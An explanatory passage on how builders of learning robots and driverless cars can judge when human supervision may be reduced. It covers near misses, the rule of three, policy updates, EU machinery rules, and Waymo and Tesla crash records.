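Some near misses involve no takeover, as when the gripper opens early and someone happens to have a hand under the cup. A robot that learns only from takeovers would treat this as a perfect handover. Luck can also distort what a robot learns from outcomes. ROVE gives more weight to good outcomes than bad ones, so that the robot learns from the best recoveries. Suppose a cup slips halfway out of the gripper ten times and falls five of those times, with a score of 0 when it stays and −500 when it falls. The average is −250, but ROVE's weighting gives an estimate of −150. That makes sense if skill saved the five cups,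 because the robot can copy what worked, but if it was luck, the robot will underestimate the danger.

Builders can catch more of these cases by measuring how close each handover came to going wrong. They could record the smallest gap between the tea and the rim, or how far the gripper was from the person's hand when it opened. The robot can then learn from a near miss that nobody noticed. At 200 handovers a day, it gets 200 of these measurements even if nobody intervenes.

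These measurements still don't cover situations that the person never allows. If someone always takes over when the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of a face, the robot gets no practice at closer distances. Later, when it works unsupervised, a person may suddenly lean to within 8 centimetres of the gripper. ROVE started some recordings partway through the task to get more varied data. The kitchen robot's builders could do the same by starting the arm 8 centimetres from a mannequin's face, with cold water in the cup, and having an operator show it how to back away.

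## Deciding when supervision can be reduced

Suppose the kitchen robot has made 3,000 handovers in fifteen days without injuring anyone, and its builders want to reassign the person who watches it. This record is only weak evidence that the robot is safe, because a robot that injures someone once in 3,000 handovers on average would get that far without an injury about 37% of the time.

### What a clean record proves

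If the chance of an injury is p per handover, the chance of N handovers without one is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). This falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if there are no injuries in N handovers, the injury rate is below about 3/N per handover, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

The 3,000 clean handovers therefore show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean handovers, or 150 days for one robot doing 200 a day. A company with 1,000 robots could collect that many in under four hours, but those handovers might not involve any children or cracked cups. If the true rate were just under one in 10,000, those robots would injure nearly 20 people a day.

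The builders must also choose the number of trials in advance and count every injury. If they restart the count after each injury, a robot that injures someone once in 10,000 handovers has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it will eventually pass by luck. After one injury, the upper limit on the injury rate rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 handovers.

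A safety record collected under supervision is weaker evidence of how safe the robot is alone. If the supervisor catches 95% of the errors that would injure someone, 30,000 handovers without an injury show that the robot and supervisor together injure someone less than once in 10,000 handovers. The robot alone could injure someone up to 20 times as often, or once in 500 handovers.

### What an update does to the record

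The rule of three also assumes that the robot doesn't change. After the builders retrain the policy on new corrections, the old record is for a different policy. The new one may grip lidded cups better but pour worse. If the builders update it every 30 days, each version makes 6,000 handovers, so a clean record for one version shows only that the rate is below one in 2,000.

The driverless taxi company Waymo mostly combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would make its comparisons less precise. Its cars have about 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, so they should have about two in 3 million miles on a new release. If they have four, the update may have doubled the risk, but four or more would happen about one time in seven even if the risk hadn't changed. Waymo therefore tests each new configuration against fixed criteria before release,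 rather than using the crash record to decide whether it is safe enough.

Builders can limit the damage from a bad update with a *staged release*, in which they install it on ten supervised robots before the other 990. Ten robots make 2,000 handovers a day, so an error that affects one handover in 100 should show up about 20 times on the first day. An error that affects one in 100,000 will probably go undetected.

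The builders can also replay old cases by running the new policy in a simulator from the moments just before past accidents, takeovers and near misses. This can reveal that the robot has forgotten something it had learned, but it can't reveal a new kind of mistake. The test also becomes less informative if the builders keep adjusting the policy until it passes, so they should keep some cases out of training.

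Finally, they can keep the safety functions separate from the policy. If retraining can't alter the speed and force limits, the evidence that those limits work is still valid after an update.

#### European rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, makes some of these precautions compulsory from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", though not ordinary road vehicles. A manufacturer's risk assessment must include the ways the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, as far as they can be foreseen when it goes on sale. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The rules also forbid potentially hazardous changes to safety settings during learning and require a log of safety-software versions.

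The regulation requires an outside body to assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A blocker that kept learning from new interventions would probably fall under this rule. A robot with a learning policy and a conventional, fixed speed limit might not, which gives builders another reason to keep the policy and the limit separate. The regulation doesn't set a number of clean trials after which a person may stop watching.

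### Why intervention counts mislead

Builders could instead count how often the person steps in, and withdraw supervision when the number gets low enough. But the count depends on the person as well as the robot. Suppose the robot makes the same 200 errors in each of two runs of 10,000 handovers. In the first run the person is nervous and often steps in when nothing would have happened. By the second, they have relaxed and their attention has slipped:

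| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the person catches | 190 | 160 |
| Needless interventions | 100 | 10 |
| Total interventions | 290 | 170 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 40 |

The number of interventions falls by 41%, while four times as many errors go uncaught. The builders could lower the count further by giving the robot empty cups, just as a car company could by testing on wide, quiet roads. A company that has to publish its count may be tempted to test under easier conditions, or to discourage its operators from stepping in.

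A more useful measure is what would have happened if the person had done nothing. Builders can estimate this by replaying each intervention in simulation:

1. Recreate the scene just before the person stepped in, including the positions and speeds of the cup, the arm and anyone nearby.
2. Let the same version of the policy carry on without the intervention.
3. Repeat this many times with small changes in friction, delay and how the simulated person reacts.
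4. Record how often the replays end in a spill or collision, and how severe it is.

Suppose the replays never end in contact for 200 of the 290 interventions, end in contact 10% of the time for 60, and half the time for the other 30. The interventions then prevented an expected 60 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.5 = 21 contacts. The builders still have to add the errors that got through. They can also replay those errors to check the simulator, because they know how each one really ended.

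Using a related method, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on the simulator, but they give some evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure quickly on the road.

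### Waymo's record without a driver

Cars provide the largest body of evidence on what happens after the supervisor leaves. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

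| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle ran into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

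Three serious crashes is a small count, but even if the long-run average over this distance were as high as nine, it would still be about 84% below the human figure. The count could rise a little, because Waymo doesn't include a crash in this category until it has the police report.

In the comparison for all injuries, Waymo raises the human crash rate because human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

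Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) used the same general approach in a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

An independent study supports the same conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

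The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the data system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

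#### What critics dispute

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026), in a headline on the IIHS study, called the human safety bar "way too low". Critics in New York used a harder standard, the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times as high. According to an editor's note in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), the researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Their figure is therefore not evidence against Waymo, but a comparison with professional drivers would still be useful. Waymo says that no public data on professional drivers' crashes and mileage are good enough to make one.

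*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, wants claims data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. This is the kind of data insurers want, but it covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

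Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show, by the rule of three, that it did better.

The cars also still have some human help. In a confusing situation, a car can request information from a remote worker, although the software continues to drive. This system can become overloaded when many cars need help at once. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a power cut in December 2025 that stalled large numbers of Waymo cars, and repeated cases of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. Such delays can harm people without appearing in crash statistics.

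### Tesla's mixed record

Tesla's evidence is harder to interpret because its cars operate under different amounts of supervision. Private owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) must watch the road. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard, but some of its cars now carry passengers with no monitor.

Tesla reported 14 crashes involving its Austin robotaxis in about their first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) used an estimate of 800,000 miles to calculate a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles, and compared this with one per 500,000 miles for the average American. On those figures, the robotaxis crashed at more than eight times the average American's rate.

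That ratio is probably too high, because companies report minor bumps that most people don't. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that human drivers crash once per 200,000 miles, including unreported bumps, which lowers the ratio to about 3.5. In the IIHS study, only 22% of the reported crashes were serious enough for a typical person to call the police. If that share applied here, Tesla would have had about three such crashes, compared with 1.6 expected for human drivers. Human drivers would have three or more by chance about 22% of the time. The share of serious crashes may be higher here, because regulators have since stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage. The monitors may also have prevented some crashes. These figures are a reason for concern, but they can't establish how the software compares with a human driver.

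In July 2026, Tesla announced that its cars without monitors had driven 380,000 miles with no "notable" incident. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that in the reported incidents other road users had hit Tesla's stationary cars, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported that the total was 1 million miles by early September.

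A million miles is too few to learn much about serious injuries. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, so Tesla would need about 18 million miles without a serious crash to show that it did better. Leaving out crashes that someone else caused also makes the record hard to compare with the human benchmarks, which include them. The robotaxi may be partly at fault in some of the excluded crashes, for instance if it stopped in an unexpected place.

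More crash reports have followed. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of service of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes an injury claim from September 2026, when an automated Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care.

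Nobody outside the company can turn these reports into reliable rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep crash descriptions confidential. Dan O'Dowd, founder of the watchdog The Dawn Project, told Fortune that Tesla was withholding details because it was afraid of what the public would learn.

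A remote operator can also cause a crash. In Houston, a Model Y stopped on a dead-end road, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour, according to Walford. The commentator Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that such cases show the robotaxis still need people to drive them when the software fails. Builders who move a supervisor from the driver's seat to a remote desk therefore have to test the remote controls too.

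For privately owned cars, Tesla compares driving with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to manual driving in its own vehicles, and calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable". Comparing only Teslas avoids differences between makes of car and their recording equipment. But drivers may turn the system on in easier conditions, and they prevent some of its crashes, so the comparison can't show that the car would be safe without a driver supervising it. Supervision has not prevented every death. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records, although redactions make it hard to tell what part the software played.

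A robotaxi can also behave dangerously for a long time without hitting anyone. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, the problem has not yet shown up in the crash record.

### Robots at home and at work

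Robots in homes and workplaces have no public record on this scale. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit began commercial warehouse work in 2024 in an area kept clear of people. This protects bystanders, but a clean record there isn't evidence of how safely Digit would work beside people. 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. It offered remote operators for chores the robot couldn't yet do alone. The owner would schedule these sessions, and the robot could learn from them.

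NHTSA's reporting order covers only vehicles, and home robots appear to have no similar public register of working hours, near misses and injuries. US companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about product defects that could cause serious injury, but defect reports aren't enough to calculate an injury rate. Until companies publish both injuries and hours of use, buyers can't check whether a robot is safe enough to leave unsupervised.

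#### Who has agreed to the risk?

A robot's owner can accept its terms of use, and a passenger can choose to get into a driverless car, but dinner guests, cleaners and pedestrians usually haven't agreed to anything, and small children can't consent. When a home robot has a remote operator, guests may also not know that a stranger can see them through its cameras.

Asking every pedestrian for consent would be impossible, so public authorities decide on their behalf. Nessen reports that New York City allowed Waymo to test eight cars, provided that each had a driver behind the wheel and carried no passengers. Waymo argues against waiting for perfect technology, citing a RAND study that found releasing automated cars early could prevent more harm overall, even if they were only slightly safer than human drivers. That argument is strong when the cars are safer, but it doesn't settle who should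 bear the risk while the evidence is still coming in, or what those people should be told.

Consent is easier to arrange in a home. The owner can tell guests that the robot is still learning, and the robot can show a light whenever a remote operator is watching. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot or refuse a handover. The robot should put the cup on the table unless the person has agreed to take it.

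### Withdrawing supervision step by step

For the kitchen robot, the builders could proceed as follows:

1. Set the highest acceptable rate for each grade of injury, and list the cups, rooms and people that the tests must include.
2. Keep a person beside the robot and replay every intervention in simulation. Review a random sample of the other handovers for errors that the person missed.
3. Freeze the policy and run a number of trials chosen in advance, without restarting the count after an accident.
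4. Let the person step back during the least dangerous tasks first. The robot might hand over empty cups, then cold drinks, and hot tea last.
5. Move the person from the robot's side to a remote screen, and later to answering requests for help. Before each move, test how quickly they can respond and what the robot does if nobody answers.
6. Keep measuring near misses automatically. Otherwise the count will fall simply because nobody is there to notice them.
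7. After each update, go back at least one stage until the new policy has passed the old cases and a fresh set of trials.

The builders should also decide in advance what will bring the person back. If the robot normally has two near misses a week, chance alone would produce seven or more only about once in 220 weeks, so seven is a reasonable trigger. Other triggers should include:

- any injury, or an error that could have caused a serious one;
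- a rise in unfamiliar inputs, or in how often the fixed safety functions have to step in;
- late or missing answers to requests for help;
- a change that the tests didn't cover, such as a new kind of cup or a toddler in the house.

If one of these happens, the robot should stop handing out hot drinks until a person is watching again.
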